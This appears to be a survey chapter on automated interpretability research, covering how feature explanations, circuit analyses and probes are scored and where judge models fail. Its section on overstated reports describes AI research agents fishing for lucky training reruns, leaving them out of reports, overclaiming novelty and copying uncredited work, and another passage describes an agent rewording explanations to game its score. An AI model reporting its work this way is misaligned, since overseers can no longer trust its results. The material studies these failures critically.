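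A test that uses only the texts with the strongest activations would miss the first kind of error, because a narrow explanation fits those texts. Paulo and colleagues therefore divide each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and test on ten texts from each. They found that accuracy fell on the weaker activations, most steeply for explanations based on the top excerpts.

Some features activate on too few examples to be explained. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma-2-9B never activated, and another 15% activated at most 200 times. In a different collection of texts, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

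### A fully automated pipeline

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) adapted Delphi's method to describe about 51,000 "signals" in three small models without human judgment at any step. A signal is a small part of an activation that causes an attention head to connect one token to another. Each has two directions, p for the token that receives information and q for the token that supplies it.

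1. Software runs the model on 10,000 documents in chunks of 32 tokens. It scores each pair of tokens in a chunk as (x·p)(y·q), where x is the activation of the receiving token and y that of the supplying token.
2. It marks the two tokens in each of the 40 highest-scoring chunks. A version of Llama-70B fine-tuned by DeepSeek then writes one short description, or reports that it found none if it is not more than 90% certain.
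3. Software mixes the top 20 chunks with 20 random ones. A different model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, judges whether the marked tokens in each chunk fit the description.
4. Software applies a statistical test, Fisher's exact test, to check whether the judge accepts top chunks more often than random ones, and limits false discoveries to an expected 5% of the signals that pass.

In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The explaining model had instructions to be more than 90% certain, but it declined to describe fewer than 1% of signals in each of the three, so the instruction filtered out almost none of the descriptions that later failed.

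The test is also fairly easy to pass. For GPT-2 Small, the median description had an accuracy of 70%, and the judge accepted a median of 85% of the top chunks. For a description that matches both medians, the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top chunks and 9 of the 20 random ones. The p-value is about 0.009, which would usually be low enough to pass, even though the description seems to fit almost half of the random chunks. Franco and colleagues say the test is meant to distinguish signal from noise, not to measure the quality of a description, and they call the interpretations suggestive.

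The 20 top chunks in the test were among the 40 that the explaining model had already seen, so the test can't show whether a description holds for new texts or weaker activations. The pass rates also don't apply to the descriptions in the paper's most detailed examples, which came from a different model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### Why random controls are not enough

Suppose that a feature activates only on Portuguese legal text, and a model describes it as "Portuguese text". The test set has 20 excerpts from Portuguese contracts and court rulings, which activate the feature, and 20 random excerpts from English web pages, which do not. A judge that applies the description correctly gets all 40 right. The researcher then replaces the English excerpts with hard negatives, 20 Portuguese excerpts about football, cooking and the weather. The judge wrongly accepts all 20.

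| Test set | Score of "Portuguese text" | Score of "Portuguese legal text" |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese legal text and random English | 100% | 100% |
| Portuguese legal text and other Portuguese | 50% | 100% |

Larger random samples would not help much, because hardly any random texts are in Portuguese.

Detecting an explanation that is too narrow requires a different test. If the feature responds to all Portuguese but most strongly to legal text, the explanation "Portuguese legal text" is too narrow. It will still pass a test whose positive examples are all top activations, even if the test includes hard negatives, as long as those negatives don't activate the feature. Adding weakly activating texts as positive examples exposes the error, because the judge will reject Portuguese recipes that do activate the feature.

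Software can generate both kinds of test from the description by asking a language model for varied texts that fit it and similar texts that don't, then running the model under study on all of them. The description may be too broad if texts that fit it don't activate the feature, and too narrow if texts that don't fit it do. Paulo and colleagues also say that the choice of non-activating texts for scoring needs more work.

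### How often Delphi's explanations fail

In a 2026 study published on the online forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features in Gemma-2-2B by hand. They wanted each explanation to cover most of a feature's activations, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the model's output and be short enough to read easily. Of the 50 explanations, 19 (38%) failed by these standards.

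| Problem | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input, although the feature mainly predicts the next token | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One wrong explanation was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". One long explanation listed days of the week and time expressions in 89 words, when the feature responds to times and dates in formal event announcements.

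The 38% is based on 50 features, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The figure also depends on the researchers' standards, since three of the failures concern only readability. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote all the explanations, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built a research agent to fix these problems, also using Haiku 4.5. It could look up texts at any activation strength, write its own test sentences, steer the model and score its draft explanations. To test whether the word "video" was enough to activate one feature, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. They did not activate the feature, and the agent concluded that it responds to recorded evidence. Another feature responds to nouns related to television, which the agent identified correctly, whereas Delphi had named the preposition "on".

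Despite such cases, the agent did not beat Delphi on average. Human interpretability experts also wrote explanations, using prompt tests and steering, and theirs scored worst. The embedding score in the table measures how well an explanation's similarity in meaning to a text predicts whether the text activates the feature.

| Explanations of 27 features | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
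|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Averaged over all three tests, the experts scored 16 points below Delphi. The gap appears to be 26 points in the study's summary because it lists the experts' score on the detection test alone (58%) beside the three-test averages for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%).

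### Why the experts scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne see the result as weak evidence of a ceiling on scores. Many SAE features respond to a mixture of things that no short sentence can cover, so better explanations may not raise the score much. The best of the three explanations averaged 77% for the five features whose activations were spread over the widest range of tokens, against 92% for the five most concentrated ones. A ceiling could explain why the agent and Delphi scored about the same, but not why the experts scored so far below both.

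A fault in the scoring explains more of the difference between the scores. One feature responds to phrases such as "so far". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The experts wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". Their explanation scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the experts' explanation. A judge that applied both correctly would give the experts' explanation a lower score only because of non-activating texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". These are too rare in ordinary text to account for a 38-point difference, so the judge model must have misapplied the longer explanation.

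The embedding scores support the same conclusion. They don't require a judge model to follow a complicated rule, and the experts trailed by less than two points on them.

Detection scores also don't measure whether an explanation correctly describes a feature's output. The experts' explanation of one feature, that it anticipates a next word related to applications, scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's input scored 85.5%. Knowing what a feature makes the model write next is of limited help in picking out the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues had already found features of this kind, including one that promotes words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. They proposed a separate intervention score, which measures how much steering with the feature makes the explanation easier to guess from the model's text.

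Some of the experts' explanations may have been worse. The study had no independent human judges, and the view that the experts' explanations were better rests on the researchers' own criteria. However, Paulo and colleagues found that human explanations scored about as well as those from Llama 3.1 70B, so human authorship alone doesn't lead to low scores. The most likely cause of the low scores is that these experts wrote long, qualified explanations that the judge model could not apply.

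If so, the agent's failure to beat Delphi is weak evidence of whether its explanations were better. The agent could see its own scores, and the researchers had revised its instructions partly in response to them, so it came to write in Delphi's style. It rarely used steering, which did not raise its scores. In one run, it tested four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times to try to gain two more percentage points, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi, which suggests that a search can easily exploit this measure.

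### Refining an explanation in a loop

InterpAgent, the system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando that searches for features by comparing groups of prompts, also explains the features it finds. It starts with a one-shot explanation, then writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs the model on these texts and scores the explanation on seven measures. Four use a language model or text similarity to compare the explanation with activating and non-activating texts, two measure how far apart the activations on the two sets are, and the last is a judge model's overall rating. The agent then revises the explanation based on its weakest measures and repeats the process up to four times. If two different explanations do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as having several meanings.

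For one feature, the one-shot explanation was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent's revisions added that the texts were in informal French, a detail the one-shot explanation had missed. The positive and negative test texts written for the one-shot explanation did not differ in activation. For the top revision, the average activations were 2.5 standard deviations apart.

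The same example shows how noisy the tests are. All four revisions used nearly the same words to describe informal French in discussions of technology, but their separations were 2.5, 2.2, 1.4 and −0.7 standard deviations. A negative value means that the supposed negatives activated the feature more than the positives did. The explanations hardly differ, so most of this variation probably comes from chance differences in the test texts the language model wrote.

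Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often one of the refined explanations ranked above the original:

| Model running the loop | Features | Refined explanation ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

The paper describes the refined explanations as a consistent improvement, but up to four of them compete with a single original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would give. GPT-4o mini's result is worse than chance, meaning its original explanation won more often than a typical revision did. The agent also used the same seven measures to guide its revisions and to rank them. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new texts.

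One of the measures, InterpAgent's version of fuzzing, may also reward explanations that are too broad. It marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and prompts a language model to judge whether they caused the activation. A yes raises the explanation's score, even though random tokens usually aren't the cause. A precise explanation would lose points for correctly leading the model to answer no.

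The evidence for the discovery loop is better in one respect, because it includes a comparison with earlier human findings. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the loop on the neurons of a small model trained on Python code, using 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of syntax. In about a day of manual work, other researchers had identified four neurons that handle quotation marks, and the loop found two of them. One of the missed neurons responds to both single and double quotation marks, so a search for differences between the two was unlikely to find it.

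When the loop has to group prompts without labels, its results depend heavily on the amount of data. With 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, it scored 0.315 for agreement with the true languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard method scored 0.130. With 200 prompts in each of 17 languages and the same settings, the loop scored 0.024.

### Explaining activations directly

Activation oracles, which Balasubramanian and Feizi compared with HARP, answer questions about an activation without a set of example texts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples and found that they matched or beat earlier methods using a model's internals on all four of their auditing tasks, such as revealing a secret word. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, however, found 49% of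 an oracle's answers vague. When the same words appeared in reasoning about a complete problem and about one with missing information, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, so it may mostly have been recovering nearby text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the poor results to a bad threshold. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle that usually answered "no" had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUROC for their own sycophancy test and got at most 0.60. Better training raised the oracles' score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, but they still often invented details, and extra training on specific tasks did not make them better than linear probes. When Bauer and colleagues asked for a secret word ten times and kept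 only answers with at least 80% agreement, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the cases remained.

In a related system, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, which provides a training signal without labels. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the descriptions from four released NLAs into individual claims and had a judge model compare them with the source text. The text did not support, or directly contradicted, 76–93% of the claims. For a sentence about a singer's real name, one NLA produced three different made-up names. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model's internal state, which need not match the text, but a reader cannot tell which ones.

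The descriptions were nonetheless informative. A judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used hard negatives to test for finer detail. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic and words, so a description must include more than the topic to help answer who lent the book. During training, the descriptions became more informative on this test but also contained more unsupported claims and writing errors. The training rewards any wording that helps reconstruct the activation, whether or not it is true.

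*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write examples instead of descriptions. Given a direction, such as a probe's weights or an SAE feature, the model writes text intended to activate it. Anyone can check whether the text works by running the original model on it. Eight generated texts were enough to activate 89% of SAE features that the system had not seen in training. For directions built from known concepts, a judge model picked the right concept from ten options 96% of the time using generated texts, compared with 61% using the best matches from a search of 10 million tokens.

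However, a language model wrote worse explanations of SAE features when it used generated texts instead of ordinary ones. The generated texts are less varied, and each is written to activate the feature as strongly as possible, so they probably reveal little about its weaker activations. They are useful for finding out roughly what a probe detects, but we still need ordinary texts and hard negatives to find its limits.

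## Errors that pass when no person checks the analysis

An automated analysis can contain sensible experiments and a clear explanation, earn a good score from a judge model, and still be wrong. Someone who rechecks the numbers will find some errors, such as a misread measurement or the inflated score of the best probe in a large search. Other errors remain because the standard used to assess the analysis is flawed, as when the published answer is wrong or the judge makes the same mistake as the analyst.

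### Agreement with published explanations

Researchers can test an automated analyst by giving it a question that humans have already answered. Haklay and colleagues did this with circuits, which are sets of model components, mostly attention heads, that together perform a task. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Researchers traced this ability, called indirect object identification (IOI), to 18 attention heads in six groups. One group, the name movers, copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

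The study covered six published circuits. Two perform IOI, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. The others compare years, complete acronyms, recall an object's colour and track which box holds which object. Haklay and colleagues' research agent could look at where a head attends, which next words its output favours, and how the model's answer changes when that output is replaced with the head's output from another prompt. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component, and made 6,382 calls in all. A judge model, GPT-5, then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the human descriptions of the same circuit.

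By this measure, the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot workflow, perhaps partly because the score ignores how an explanation was reached. While studying one name mover head, the agent tried sentences about companies and concluded that the head responds only to people's names. The one-shot workflow could not have run that test. But the judge only had to recognise the head as a name mover, so the extra finding did not raise the agent's score.

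Matching against a short list also makes guessing easy. The circuit for comparing years has just two published descriptions, one for all eight of its attention heads and one for all four of its feed-forward blocks. An analyst that knew only each component's type could get every match right. The warning sign is that descriptions written without experiments score about as well as descriptions based on them.

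### A memorised circuit

Claude Opus 4.1, the model used in both workflows, could reproduce at least one of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the IOI circuit without experiments or web access, it listed heads by layer and number. It correctly grouped all 16 heads from five of the six published groups, with two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately. It named the main name movers but put two of the heads that detect repeated words in the wrong group.

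Claude's ordinary output gave little sign that it recognised the task. It did not mention this, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its reproduction of the circuit contained mistakes. However, one explanation from the one-shot workflow used the term "name mover", which comes from the paper and not from any measurement. Such a term is a reason to ask the model directly what it already knows.

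A model can make a good guess even when it has not memorised the answer. When asked about the circuit that tracks boxes and objects, Claude said it did not recognise the circuit, then outlined an algorithm much like the published one. Few plausible algorithms exist for such a simple task. An agent that studies a probe for a familiar concept can likewise guess what the probe should respond to before it sees any data.

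### What the noise test can show

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results for the memorised IOI circuit. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0 the analyst receives the true results, and at α = 1 it receives only noise. For both workflows, agreement with the published descriptions hardly changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell steeply.

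Claude must have used the experimental results to some extent, because its score fell at α = 1. An analyst that only recited the published circuit would have kept its score, since it would still have known which head it was studying.

The researchers give two possible explanations for the flat stretch before the fall. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have recovered the real pattern from noisy data. An analyst can recover the pattern by comparing prompts. Suppose a head gives the recipient's name an attention weight of 0.8 and each of ten other tokens 0.02. At α = 0.6, if the shuffle moves the large weight to another token, that token ends up with 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.49, and the recipient's name with 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.33. The wrong token then looks more important in that prompt. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak lands on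 a different token each time, while the recipient's name keeps a weight of at least 0.33. An analyst with ten prompts could notice this without knowing anything about the circuit.

The test also does not rule out that the model uses a remembered answer to interpret ambiguous results but drops it when the results clearly contradict it. And it covers only the analyst, because the judge sees the explanations but not the experiments. Adding noise to the experiments therefore cannot show whether the judge relies on its own memory.

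### Published labels that do not hold

Replication tests treat the human answer as correct, but it is sometimes wrong. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, which lowered its score. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from The Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

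With 150 examples, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true figure is very probably around half or lower. That is still far above chance, and the label was written for IOI prompts, which differ from ordinary text. "Often attends to the previous token" would be a fair description, but the published label is too strong. An analyst who repeated the published label would have scored higher than one who noticed the exceptions.

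In the circuit that tracks boxes, Prakash and colleagues had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 prompts. Only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the prompts, and one did so in 2%. For five heads, the output favoured a wrong object from the prompt above all other words in more than half of the cases. The label may describe what the group does as a whole, but it describes many of the heads poorly.

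### Swapping heads instead of comparing words

These problems led Haklay and colleagues to propose a test that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (the key-query, or KQ, weights) and another that determines what information it passes on (the output-value, or OV, weights). Software swaps one set at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities before the swap, P, with those after it, Q. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

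JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

which is 0 if the swap changes nothing. The distance between two heads is then

d = ½ [√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap)]

The researchers measured these distances on 40 prompts per task and used them to score each way of grouping the heads. For a given head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

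s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. If the distances were swapped, it would score −0.33, which suggests that it belongs in the other group. A grouping's score is the average over all its heads. Each automated column below gives the average over repeated runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
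|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Boxes and objects | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the test measures something real. The automated groupings also beat random ones, but their scores were usually close to zero, and on boxes and objects they fell well short of the published groups. Some of the best automated runs scored higher than the published groups, but each was the best of up to fifteen, so luck accounts for part of the difference. Groupings with better swap scores tended to agree more with the published ones. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small and between 0.32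 and 0.51 on three other tasks, but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M.

The swap test has an advantage over the judge because memorised answers and a wrong published label cannot affect the distances. But it checks only which heads belong together, so a correct group gets the same score whether its description is right or wrong. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, and it applies to attention heads, not probes.

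### One direction, several meanings

An explanation can also be accurate for every text the analyst saw and fail on the next collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of Google's language model BERT. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people taking documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. An analyst with only one of these collections would have had a clear and confident explanation that did not fit the other two.

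The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of 25 randomly chosen neurons and for 82% of 33 random directions, which nobody had trained to detect anything. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own. Across the four text collections in the study, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

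For example, suppose that activations have two entries and that a sentence's score along the direction under study is its first entry. In one collection, questions about songs lie near (3, 5), and in another, dated events lie near (3, −5). All other sentences in both collections have a smaller first entry. Songs and dated events therefore both score about 3, the top score in their collections, although their activations are far apart in the second entry, which doesn't affect the score. The top sentences within each collection resemble each other because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, whatever the direction.

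Some directions have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words whose frequency rises or falls steadily along a neuron's direction. They found this pattern in 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the two Wikipedia collections, but only 7% showed it in both the novels and that collection.

A probe can produce the same illusion if its training data, its test data and the texts used to explain it all come from one source. The "living room" feature that stopped working in French is a related failure in a sparse autoencoder. To detect the problem, an analyst has to sort the top-scoring texts by source and read each group separately. If the analyst would describe the groups differently, or if nearly all the texts come from one source, the explanation describes the collection as much as the probe. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024),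 a study of how attention heads work with individual neurons, made a check of this kind. Its top examples for each head and neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile. Two parts is a weak requirement, and the study did not examine activations below the neurons' top range.

### Reports that overstate the results

Sound experiments can still lead to a misleading write-up. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real gain.

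The agents' reports made their work look better than it was. Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky ones, which inflates results in the same way as reporting the best probe from a sweep. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also described their methods at length as new and effective, although the methods had little effect and drew on existing work. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, scored higher by partially copying the human method, which it did not credit.

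Selective reporting shows up in the run log. If the log contains forty training runs and the report mentions three, a reader of the report cannot know how much of the result is luck.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different fault. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked researchers from the original teams to review the results. One question, which was close to probing, was how to detect a shift in the data given to a prediction model for tables. The agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals offered no useful signal.

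The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests and gave the paper 1 out of 6. The other paper, on the personas that language models adopt, received 2 out of 6. The reviewers may have been stricter because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred approaches. But the paper itself shows that its claim about all possible signals rests on only six failed statistics. A probing agent would make the same mistake if it tried a few layers, found nothing and reported that the model does not represent the concept.

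AI reviewers had pointed out much the same faults before the agents finished, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. A draft that gains caveats with every revision while its main experiment stays the same is therefore a warning sign, even though the caveats make it look more careful.

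Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive. The agents dropped attractive claims when later tests refuted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the mistake each time. Epoch's findings were different, and the choice of model doesn't fully explain why. GPT-5.6 Sol honestly reported a negative finding in a repeat of the tables study but left its reruns out of the report for Epoch. One difference between the tasks is that Epoch's agents had a numerical score to raise. A search for the probe with the highest AUROC looks more like Epoch's task, though the evidence comes from only a handful of runs.

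Owen and Bye say it is unclear whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. An untrustworthy analyst model could also mislead its users deliberately, and its report might look no different from one containing an honest mistake.

### When the analyst and the judge make the same mistake

Pipelines often have a second model check the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

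FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, 3.5% pass both (0.01 + 0.28 × 0.09). With a correlation of 1, 10% pass both, and the second model catches no false claims that the first missed.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, first using the models' text answers and then linear probes trained to tell true claims from false ones. With probes, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the probes did not make the models' errors more independent. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text answers, so the whole gain came from the probes being more accurate. The correlation may be higher in practice, because a judge usually checks text that another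 model wrote, not a fixed list of claims.

In the same study, pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. For one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

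Other studies find the same pattern in text answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. The overestimate was larger for models from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

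Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

n = k/[1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

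Shared training data is a natural explanation for matching errors, but its effect is hard to isolate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of judge erred in the same places. It lists shared training as one possible cause, alongside unstated marking conventions, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot separate them. The IOI circuit is a clearer case, because Claude and GPT-5 recalled the same published findings about it. If one of those findings were wrong, an analyst could repeat it and a judge could approve it, both from memory, without looking at the experiments.

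Checking each model's answers for contradictions sometimes reveals an error that two models share, which comparing the models with each other does not. Suppose a researcher asks two models whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If both models answer yes each time, both are wrong about one of the claims. If both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

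### Human analysts err too

Much of the evidence supports the common reply that people make the same mistakes. People wrote the labels for head 2.6 and the 40 value fetchers. Bolukbasi and colleagues also showed their annotators 29 sets of random sentences, without telling them which sets were random. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of these sets, and both did in four. Human review is unreliable as well. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

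The reply is weaker on shared errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 on the same three datasets. This comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as the one most of the 100 human annotators chose. If most annotators made the same mistake, it would count as correct and a model that avoided it would count as wrong. The true difference is therefore probably smaller, but it would disappear only if people shared many such mistakes.

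An error in an automated pipeline can also affect many more results than a researcher's mislabeling of one attention head. Franco and colleagues' pipeline used the same prompt and the same judge to describe about 51,000 signals, so a flaw in either could affect thousands of descriptions in the same way.

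## Checking an automated result before relying on it

A quick check of an automated result can prevent a lot of wasted work. Control tasks and text-only baselines take minutes and use data the researcher already has. Testing on data from another source requires new labelled examples, steering requires more model runs, and tests with known answers require specially trained models. Human review is usually the scarcest resource, so it makes sense to save it for results that have passed the less demanding checks.

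### Control tasks

A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred in the training and test data, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

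A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the arbitrary ones right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8% right, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Memorisation could easily account for the network's extra 0.1 points on the real labels.

The same calculation helps when a search produces two probes with similar scores:

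| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Larger | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

A search that ranks probes by accuracy will choose the larger probe, which scores 0.94, over the linear probe, which scores 0.92. But the larger probe also reaches 0.85 on meaningless labels, so its extra 0.02 may come from its greater capacity. The linear probe's score is better evidence that the activations contain the concept in an easily readable form. Selectivity matters less to someone who only needs a detector, and for that purpose the larger probe is better if it still scores 0.94 on new data from its intended setting.

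Researchers can often raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real labels fell by only 0.1 points and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

The arbitrary labels in a control need some pattern that carries over from the training data to the test data. A script that shuffles the training labels does not provide one. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of probes for ten emotions, reports 10.6% accuracy for a probe trained on shuffled labels, where chance is 10%. Memorising a random label for one text does not help with a different text, so almost any probe would have scored about the same, and this control confirms little more than the level of chance.

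*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a better-designed control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when researchers patch them into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had learned more than position.

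Low selectivity can come from the activations or the control task rather than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method got 74% of the arbitrary labels right, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. A control task assigns these labels by word, so they are easier to learn from activations that clearly reveal which word is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that the task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorizes each word's label does best.

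Even a highly selective probe may have learned a shortcut, such as a few telltale words.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the same examples, labels and split as the probe but takes only the text as input. It is often a logistic regression on word counts, with less weight given to common words, and takes seconds to train. In the emotion study, the best probe had an accuracy of 63.6%, which was 53 points above the shuffled-label control but only 9 points above this baseline's 54.6%.

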